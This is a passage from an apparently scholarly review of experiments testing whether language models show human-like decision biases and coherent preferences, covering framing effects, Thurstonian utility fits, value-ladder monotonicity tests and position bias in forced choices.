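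This shows that describing a bias in the prompt can produce that bias in a model's answers. It doesn't show that models pick up biases from such descriptions in training. The abstract was in the prompt, and the model was instructed to answer using only the information provided, so copying the people in the abstract was a reasonable way to comply.

Bets that look nothing like the published ones would help to settle the matter, and questions about ordinary purchases are a partial substitute. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a customer's tastes to six models and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $360, and up to $500 for one listed at $430. The first flight is then worth $40 more than its price to the traveller and the second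 $70 more, so the second could cost $30 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues also asked the models for that figure directly. An answer of $10 would conflict with the separate estimates about the amount, and a negative answer would reverse the ranking.

The amounts conflicted often, in 42% to 88% of comparisons depending on the model. Clear reversals were much rarer. GPT-5.5 had one in 48 comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the most, had six in 48. Reversals were rarer than in the betting experiment partly because Ford and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a reversal only when sampling error could not explain either answer. Another likely reason is that both of their questions asked for dollar amounts. If reversals come from a mismatch between choosing and naming a price, two questions in the same units should produce fewer.

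### The disease problem and its relatives

Tversky and Kahneman changed people's choices just by describing outcomes as losses instead of gains. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tried the same manipulation on models that answer without reasoning first. In their four scenarios, a disease threatened 600 people, a financial loss threatened $600,000, a storm threatened 600 pieces of equipment, and a wildfire threatened 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saved a third of what was at risk, and the risky option saved all or none of it. Each scenario appeared in both a gain and a loss wording, so the topic could not explain a difference in the models' choices between the two.

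| Who chose | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| People, disease problem, 1981 | 72% | 22% |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, and four shifted further than the 1981 participants. With the gain wording, four of the six took the safe option almost every time, whereas people were more divided. With the loss wording, only Llama 4 Maverick chose the same option almost every time. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the size of the effect varied between versions by 7 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

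The researchers also let the models read up to four short information cards about the options before choosing. This usually reduced the effect. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, though GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a model may have switched to the safe option because of the new information while remaining just as sensitive to wording.

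With the cards, almost all of the remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak version, in which "400 people will die for certain". This version is also the closest to the famous problem. The models may have recognised it, or the mention of deaths may itself have influenced their choices. Mandel's objection to the original also applies, since "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400. Without the cards, however, the effect was large even where the loss wording concerned only equipment and forest, so memory of the disease story cannot fully explain it. A model might still recognise the numbers in the storm scenario, which are the same as the original's.

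Framing has a milder effect when a model can answer "uncertain". In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions and could answer yes, no or uncertain. Restating a probability as a loss instead of a gain changed the answer in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32%. But 1,982 of those changes were from uncertain to no or from yes to uncertain. At most 171 cases, under 3% of the total, could have been switches between yes and no. A forced choice turns a change in caution into a complete reversal, which is one reason the gaps in the table are so large.

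### More human preferences, more accurate beliefs

Economists have tested models for a wider set of human biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions from the psychology literature, with 100 responses per question. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and six tested preferences, such as whether the model prefers known odds to unknown ones.

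One preference question was a gain-loss problem from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first scenario, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

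GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their responses, while Meta's Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both scenarios. Both scenarios were in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate, so the first three models contradicted themselves within one answer, and separate sessions can't explain this particular bias.

Among the four largest models, preferences and beliefs diverged:

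| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly correct answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give the typical human answer to a preference question, and about 41 points more likely to give the correct answer to a belief question. Preferences became less coherent as accuracy improved, which is some evidence against the view that greater capability removes incoherence.

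Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help with beliefs. They did not test either idea. The difference may also arise partly because a belief question has a right answer that training can reward. Answers to preference questions break the rules of expected utility only in combination, so training that scores one answer at a time has nothing to correct.

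The scoring is also somewhat narrow. In the gain-loss problem, a response counts as rational only if it takes the sure option both times, although a risk-seeking agent could gamble both times and still maximise expected utility. This doesn't affect the main result for that problem, because the three models that failed gave the contradictory pattern seen in humans.

When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, the share of rational preference answers rose by only about four points. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors, with an instruction to avoid those errors. On the three questions closest to those findings, rational answers fell by about 29 points compared with the simpler instruction, and human-like answers rose by about 20. Together with the loss-aversion experiment, this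 makes it more plausible that published accounts of a bias can strengthen that bias in models, even when they come with a warning.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

The models in that study date from 2022 to 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, some with such training and some without, and 360 people. Each chose between two gambles in each of three pairs, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, changed gains to losses, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one.

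The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For their conversational counterparts, the correlation was below 0.5. Pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training explains the difference. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

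Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing and that people are less sensitive to it than conversational models. But while the disease problem rewords the same outcomes, their test changes the outcomes by flipping the sign, so that winning $3,500 becomes losing $3,500. Their score counts an agent as consistent if it switches options when the sign changes. An agent that maximises average payoff switches, because it takes the gamble when the payoffs are gains and the sure loss when they are losses. Someone with the classic human pattern also switches, taking the sure gain but gambling to avoid the loss. Someone who always prefers certainty, as expected utility theory allows, never switches and so gets the worst possible score.

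The result for people is therefore not evidence that they resist framing. The evidence that reasoning models resist it is better, though indirect. These models mostly chose like an agent that calculates average payoffs, and such an agent gets the same answer however the outcomes are worded. But three pairs of gambles are a small basis for a general claim.

The betting experiment, which used newer models, gives another reason for caution. If models at their highest reasoning settings both chose and priced bets by average payoff, their choices and prices should agree whenever one bet is better on average. They would disagree only on closely matched pairs, where a model might break ties by choosing the safer bet. If they also disagree on other pairs, reasoning has made the models' choices more orderly without making their prices follow the same ranking. Ge and colleagues asked only for choices,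 so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models closely matched people's choices, and the reasoning models were further off. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human choices, at 0.42. The human choices were almost unrelated to average payoff, with a correlation of 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

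Models and people also responded in opposite ways to a change of format. In some questions, the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This moved people's choices closer to the payoff maximiser's. It moved the leading models' choices further away, moderately for the reasoning models and a great deal for the conversational ones. A model can therefore share a human bias in one format without sharing whatever changes people's choices in another.

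### Stated principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle and then choose against it, so their stated preferences differ from their revealed ones. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for the same gap in language models, using 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters. They asked each question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then posed specific cases in which only one of two options followed it. Their simplest measure is the difference between how often the model endorses the principle and how often it follows it, so a model that endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in 50% of cases has a deviation of 0.4.

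The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the two models differed by topic. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity, at 0.62, compared with 0.29 for Gemini. On moral questions, Gemini deviated by 0.42 and GPT-4.1 by 0.24. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, which means that its choices in specific cases went entirely against the principle it had stated.

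A model can have an average deviation of this size and still follow its principles most of the time. A fall from 95% to 60%, for example, is a deviation of 0.35. In some pairs, the two questions are also about different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and says whether he prefers the better-looking woman or the one who earns more. A model could think that most people care more about looks and still pick the higher earner for Peter without contradicting itself. In another pair, the model first considers sacrificing one person to save five, and a later case raises the number sacrificed to two, a change many people would consider relevant.

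In a more informative pair of questions, a model says that language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse and, in another session, for an engineer. Neither choice alone proves anything, because the question allows no neutral answer. But if the model reliably picks "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, its answers follow the stereotype it said models should avoid.

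Even these cases reveal preferences only in a limited sense, since the model just states a choice that has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. That agreement would be surprising if the wording of each question created the models' preferences, although similar training could make different models respond to the same wording in the same way.

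## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

The experiments described so far looked for contradictions between a model's answers to a few kinds of question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead collected thousands of a model's choices among hundreds of outcomes and measured how well one utility function fit them all. The fit was good, and better for more capable models. This is the strongest case so far that language models have coherent preferences.

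### Thousands of forced choices

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some involve the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others involve the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B".

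The researchers asked each question ten times with the two options in each order and pooled the 20 answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore comes out as evenly split between the options, which the researchers controversially treat as indifference.

Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only a sample of them. The default was 8,965 pairs per model, according to the version Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS. A program chose the pairs as the answers came in, favouring outcomes with few comparisons so far and pairs that looked close in value, since the answer to an easy comparison adds little information.

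### Turning choices into utilities

To get from choices to utilities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It is a random utility model, meaning that it treats choices as the product of one underlying ranking plus independent random noise. Each outcome has a mean utility μ, and on any one occasion its utility lands somewhere around that mean, with variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. The probability of choosing x over y is then

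P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the two means are one unit apart and both variances are 1, the distance is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, and the chooser picks the better outcome about 76% of the time. With means two units apart, this rises to 92%. With means one unit apart but variances of 4, it falls to 64%, because the noise more often hides the difference. A later study that borrows the method, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), fixes every variance at 1, so that only the gap between the means matters.

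A computer searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable. This fits 1,000 numbers to 8,965 pairs, so some of the fit could be due to chance. The researchers therefore tested each fit on other randomly drawn pairs that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the fitted utilities favour the outcome that the model chose more often. It was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated chooser that tossed a coin.

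A utility function that correctly predicts 92% of choices it wasn't fitted to must have captured some real order in them, as the coin-tossing comparison shows, though all of those choices were between outcomes already on the list. This partly answers the objection from some philosophers that such representations are easy to produce, because one can always find a utility function for choices already made.

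### Signs of coherence in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation between these scores and the accuracy of the fitted utilities was 0.76. More capable models also had more transitive preferences. The researchers computed the chance that a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle, which fell below 1% for the largest models. For GPT-4o it was about 2.5%, if the logarithm they report is base ten.

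Larger models were also more decisive. On average, GPT-4o chose the outcome it favoured 90.3% of the time. The coin-tosser averaged 58.7%, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues take decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but they concede that a model's preferences could be decisive and still be randomly arranged. Every answer was a forced choice, so these results are better evidence about transitivity than about completeness.

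The fit is also good for models newer than those of 2024. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by country, religion or animal species. Across 28 fits, accuracy on held-out choices averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%.

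Models' internal activity also provides some evidence. Mazeika and colleagues showed models one outcome at a time and trained a linear formula to predict the outcome's utility from this activity. The formula did little better than chance in a small Llama model, but in a 70-billion-parameter one it came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit. So the larger model's activity contains information about how it will rank an outcome before it has anything to compare the outcome with. This counts against the idea that such models construct every preference from the wording of the comparison, although the formula can detect information that the model never uses to choose.

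### Gambles and delays

To test for expected utility, the researchers added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to the list of options. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87. This pattern also held, less strongly, when the model had to supply the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the candidates who might win, weighted by the odds the model gives each one.

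This test is stricter than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. Under those axioms, distances between utilities come from choices among lotteries, while in the Thurstonian model they come from how consistently the chooser favours one outcome over another. The two measures need not agree, so an agent could obey all the axioms and still fail the test. They increasingly do agree, which is good evidence of structure in the models' choices.

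The results on delayed rewards, however, suggest a failure of coherence, although the researchers don't present them that way. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and some other sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + k × delay), and more capable models tended to fit it better. People discount similarly, which makes them change their minds as a date approaches.

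Suppose k is 0.1 per month, and an agent must choose between $1,000 now and $1,300 in five months. It values the later payment at 1,300 ÷ 1.5, or about $867, so it takes the $1,000. If both payments are delayed by another 20 months, the smaller is worth about $333 today and the larger about $371, so the agent plans to wait for the larger. But once those 20 months have passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again. An agent that discounts the future by the same percentage each month never switches like this. Every choice in the experiment was between money now and money later, so the results could not show a model switching, but the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would.

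### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results concern how models trade off lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving different numbers of people from each of several countries, then fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are fitted constants. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there has the same utility as about ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

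By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

These rates describe the fitted curves, but GPT-4o never agreed to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest error in the fitted utilities can also produce a large error in the rate. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would imply a rate of a hundred to one instead of ten to one. The rates also change with the task in which the choice is presented.

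### Whether the ranking affects anything else

A ranking matters more for safety if it guides what a model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking holds for free-text answers as well as for choices between "A" and "B", but the models were still only asked what they would choose.

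Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences between outcomes affect their work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

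Entries written for outcomes the models ranked higher won only 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. They should have won more often if the models valued the outcomes in a way that affected their work. The models could write better entries, since those written after an explicit appeal to try hard beat those written without one 76.8% of the time. Entries did worse when winning would fund a clearly harmful cause, beating otherwise similar entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

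Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that those outcomes motivate it. Their result covers only writing tasks and promised rewards, so the same ranking might still influence a model that chooses between actions directly. But the result is evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a description of what a model is trying to bring about.

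### Making an option better

All the fits above use a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences still make sense when an outcome gets better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Gustafsson's sweetening uses the same principle to detect indifference.

The researchers built "value ladders" from outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder varies one valued feature over seven steps, from T1, the worst, to T7, the best. T4 is the original outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the three worse versions and the three better ones, and people revised the ladders that had obvious faults. The researchers left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $10, and outcomes where neither direction is clearly better, such as growth in the number of Hindus. *Incoherent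 Values?*, an online presentation by the researchers' laboratory, MINT Lab, gives one ladder in full. At T4, a person is happy for ten minutes. At T1 they feel a faint flicker of contentment, at T6 they are as happy as they have ever been, and at T7 they are happier than that.

A model can't be at fault for disagreeing with a badly made ladder, so Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 audit the 146 candidates in three ways:

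- It compared every pair of steps in both orders. In 123 ladders it agreed with the intended order at least 95% of the time.
- It argued for and against the claim that each step up improved only the intended feature. The researchers dropped 22 ladders with strong evidence of a flaw, leaving 124.
- It sorted the seven steps after the researchers had shuffled them. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.

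One hundred ladders survived all three tests. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed the second test, but the researchers also kept 115 with inconclusive results. Some of the surviving ladders may therefore have steps that change more than one thing or that hardly differ.

In the main experiment, models compared each of a ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder. They made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 4,200 choices per ladder and about 420,000 per model. The results for each ladder and outside outcome form a curve of seven win rates, one per step. The curve passes the main test, which the researchers call strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one step to the next.

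When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves against outside outcomes rose without a dip. Random choices would produce about one such curve in 500, so the result is far from random, but it falls well short of the near-perfect score that Ajayi and colleagues expected of a coherent agent.

### When a dip is a cycle

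One of the outside outcomes was saving an alligator from death. Here is an invented curve for the happiness ladder against the alligator:

| Step | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen over the alligator | 5% | 20% | 60% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The model usually prefers T3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to T4, but it prefers T4 to T3 when it compares them directly. These preferences form a cycle, which a money pump could exploit. MINT Lab reports that GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, chose happiness over saving the alligator less often at T4 than at T3, and less often at T7 than at T6.

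A dip produces a cycle like this only if the rate at which the model chooses the step over the alligator falls below 50%. If the model chose T5 over the alligator 90% of the time and T6 only 80% of the time, it would still prefer both steps to the alligator, so there would be no cycle. The Thurstonian model allows such a dip. Suppose saving the alligator has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 1. A step with mean 1 and variance 0.2 would beat it 82% of the time, while a better step with mean 1.2 and variance 3 would beat it only 73% of the time, because the better step's utility varies more.

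No choice of variances can make a dip cross the 50% line, however, because the side of the line a probability falls on depends only on which option has the higher mean. Dips that cross the line are therefore inconsistent with any single utility function, while other dips are inconsistent only with simpler versions of the model, such as the one with equal variances. The strict test counts both kinds, so 40.5% is the share of curves with at least one dip of either kind. The share that contain a cycle can be no higher.

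### Is the strict test too strict?

A curve fails the strict test if it dips at all. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that runs 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75%, 90%, which fails because it drops two points. Chance alone could cause many such failures. If two neighbouring steps each had a true win rate of 50% and the 20 trials at each step were independent, the better step would score lower about 44% of the time.

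To meet this objection, the researchers also used less strict measures. Isotonic regression finds the closest fit to the observed curve that never reverses direction, and its R² is the share of the variation that this fit explains. The average R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. A second test found a reliable upward trend across the individual trials in 77.2% of curves. Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were better with the real steps than with shuffled ones for 95.1% of the ladder–model combinations.

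So the models respond to the feature the ladder varies, and most curves mostly rise. But these measures don't show how many of the dips matter. The example with the two-point dip has an R² above 0.999, and the invented alligator curve, which contains a full cycle, has an R² of 0.96. An average of 0.93 is therefore compatible with many cycles. A better answer to the objection would be to count the dips that cross 50% and are too large to be due to chance.

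Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature 0, at which a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. This removes much of the random noise, so chance probably explains fewer dips than the 44% calculation suggests. But it also exaggerates small differences, so a large dip may reflect a near tie. If a model's probability of choosing happiness slips from 51% to 49% between two steps, its answers can switch from happiness every time to the alligator every time.

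The strict test can also be too easy. A flat curve never falls, so a model that always or never chose the ladder's outcome would pass. A model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder's outcome in half the trials at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average curves were notably flat, and only 58.0% of them showed a reliable upward trend. Part of its high score may come from preferences between the ladder's topic and the outside outcome that were too strong for any step on the ladder to change.

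### Reasoning, size and post-training

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Curves without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

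Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, and the smallest gained the most. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. With reasoning, fewer of the GPT-5.4 models' curves dipped, but fewer also had a reliable upward trend. For Nano, that share fell from 86.1% to 76.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than better ordering.

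Model size mattered less than one would expect from *Utility Engineering*. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the small model's preferences more orderly. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

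GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, had the lowest score, 10.1%. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which also had post-training to make it act as an assistant, scored 79.5% without reasoning. MINT Lab considers this strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that post-training selects among them.

The comparison is not clean, because the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers and the other models by counting their answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so the base model was very unlikely to produce a flat curve, and a fall of a fraction of a percentage point would count as a dip. Its preferences also had plenty of structure, since 87.4% of its curves had a reliable upward trend. An appendix describes its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Post-training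 may well make preferences more orderly, but a fair test would score the base and post-trained models in the same way.

Coherence also varied by topic. Without reasoning, the average was 68% for the four ladders about life and species, 40% for the one about religion and 38% for the three about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would spread failures evenly, and that models may instead be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But these averages come from only a few ladders, and simple noise would also cause more failures in topics whose options are closer in value.

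### How both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues tested their fits on random pairs from a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike. Most of these pairs are far apart in value, so a utility function can predict most of a model's choices while getting many of the close ones wrong. Neighbouring steps on a ladder, by contrast, are close by design. This also matters when testing for cycles, because three random outcomes seldom include two of nearly equal value, while two neighbouring steps and an outside outcome always include two that are similar.

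A curve can also fail the strict test at any of six steps. If each step up had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of curves would pass (0.92⁶), close to the observed 59.5%. GPT-4o's fitted utilities mispredicted about 8% of held-out choices. The two error rates measure different things, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that 92% accuracy and a 59.5% pass rate could reflect similar degrees of order.

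The disagreement about scale may have a similar explanation. Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to the best of 2024, and the weakest could barely answer the questions consistently. Most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested were much more capable. If coherence rises steeply as models learn to understand the options and then levels off, both groups would be right about the models they tested.

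One utility function therefore predicts a model's choices well overall, but it is unreliable for close comparisons. The preference-reversal experiments also used close comparisons, since many of the pairs of bets had nearly equal expected values. Both groups of researchers asked only for choices, so neither could have found a conflict between choosing and pricing. Like the people Loomes and Pogrebna tested, a model could choose as if from one noisy ranking and still put the higher price on the bet it would turn down.

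## Swapped options, changed formats and added alternatives

Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utility functions to answers averaged over both orders of each question. Averaging cancels a bias toward one position, but it also hides how often position decided the answer. A model whose choice changes when two options are swapped may have no preference between them, or it may have a preference that the order overrides.

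### The swap test

To find out whether position matters, an experimenter asks the same question twice, exchanges the options the second time, and records which slot the model picks. A model that chooses by content has to change slots to stay with the same option. Here are four invented models choosing between X and Y:

| Model | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average for X | Same slot both times |
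|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Mildly prefers X, with a strong pull to the first slot | 98% | 12% | 55% | 87% |
| Strongly prefers X, with no pull | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10% |

The first two models have the same average but differ in the last column, because a model that chooses by coin flip picks the same slot only half the time.

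Averaging the third model's choice percentages across the two orders can understate its preference for X. Suppose that content and position add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. The model's preference for X contributes 1, and the first slot contributes 3 to whichever option occupies it. X then has log-odds of 4 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, which correspond to 98% and 12%. These average 55%, but without the position effect the model would pick X 73% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1, which corresponds to the correct 73%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* corrects for position in this way, while Mazeika and colleagues pooled the answers themselves.

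### Indifference or a pull towards one slot

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders when forced to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Where GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Across many models, utility functions fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted new choices much better than functions fitted without averaging.

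These results show that the models have preferences despite the order effects. They don't show that answering "A" means indifference, because a fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. The bias would decide close comparisons but be outweighed by stronger preferences in the others, and averaging over both orders would improve the fit by cancelling it.

The two readings differ in how much the sum must increase to change the answer. An indifferent model should choose the money after any noticeable increase, whereas a model with a strong pull toward "A" would keep answering "A" until the money was worth enough more than the car to outweigh that pull. Testing only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 can't show how wide the range of sums is over which the model keeps answering "A".

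The distinction matters little for ranking the options, because averaging over both orders finds the preferred option under either reading if the effect of order is constant. It matters more to someone using the model, who normally asks once and in one order.

### Portfolios that are better, different or equal

A better test varies how far apart the options are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked seven open-weight models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A typical question offered a choice between a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation and a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. Because anyone can inspect an open-weight model's internal scores, the researchers could read the probability of each option's label directly, which rules out sampling noise. Each model saw 180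 pairs of each kind, with the options in both orders.

| Kind of pair | Position decided the choice | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4–20% |
| Both score equally on the model's fitted utility function | 42% | 27–59% |

The order of the options did not decide any of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was plainly better. Order decided more choices as the options came closer in value, but even among pairs that were supposedly equal under the fitted functions, the models picked the same portfolio in both orders 58% of the time. These functions evidently missed some of what the models were responding to.

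Dividing the published estimate for the effect of position by the estimate for one percentage point of annual return gives roughly the extra return needed to cancel the position effect. The first slot was worth about 2.2 points of return for Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B and about 4.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google's Gemma 4 31B slightly favoured the second slot, by about 0.4 points. These models otherwise respond to a two-point difference in return, so position was overriding small preferences as well as breaking exact ties. The effect isn't a fixed trait of a model, since Qwen 3 8B favoured the first slot in the main set of pairs and the second in randomly drawn ones.

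Larger commercial models do this too. When both labels described the same portfolio, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked the same label almost every time. This is harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

Asking for reasoning didn't remove the effect of position in the four small models tested. It made them more responsive to return, but it strengthened the effect of position even more. By the same calculation, the first slot's effect on Llama 3.1 8B's choices rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 points of return to 14. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first slot to favouring the second, and its position bias roughly doubled. Reasoning aloud may lead a small model to find arguments for whichever option it considers first, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

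### Sooner and later rewards

An option's position can also decide the answer to a question when one option is clearly better. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline. If it was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

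Qwen3-4B, a small model that answers without reasoning first, picked the ten-year option in 47–53% of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model was consistently following the position of the options, although the near-even split looks like guessing. Changing the format of the labels or the size of the later reward made almost no difference.

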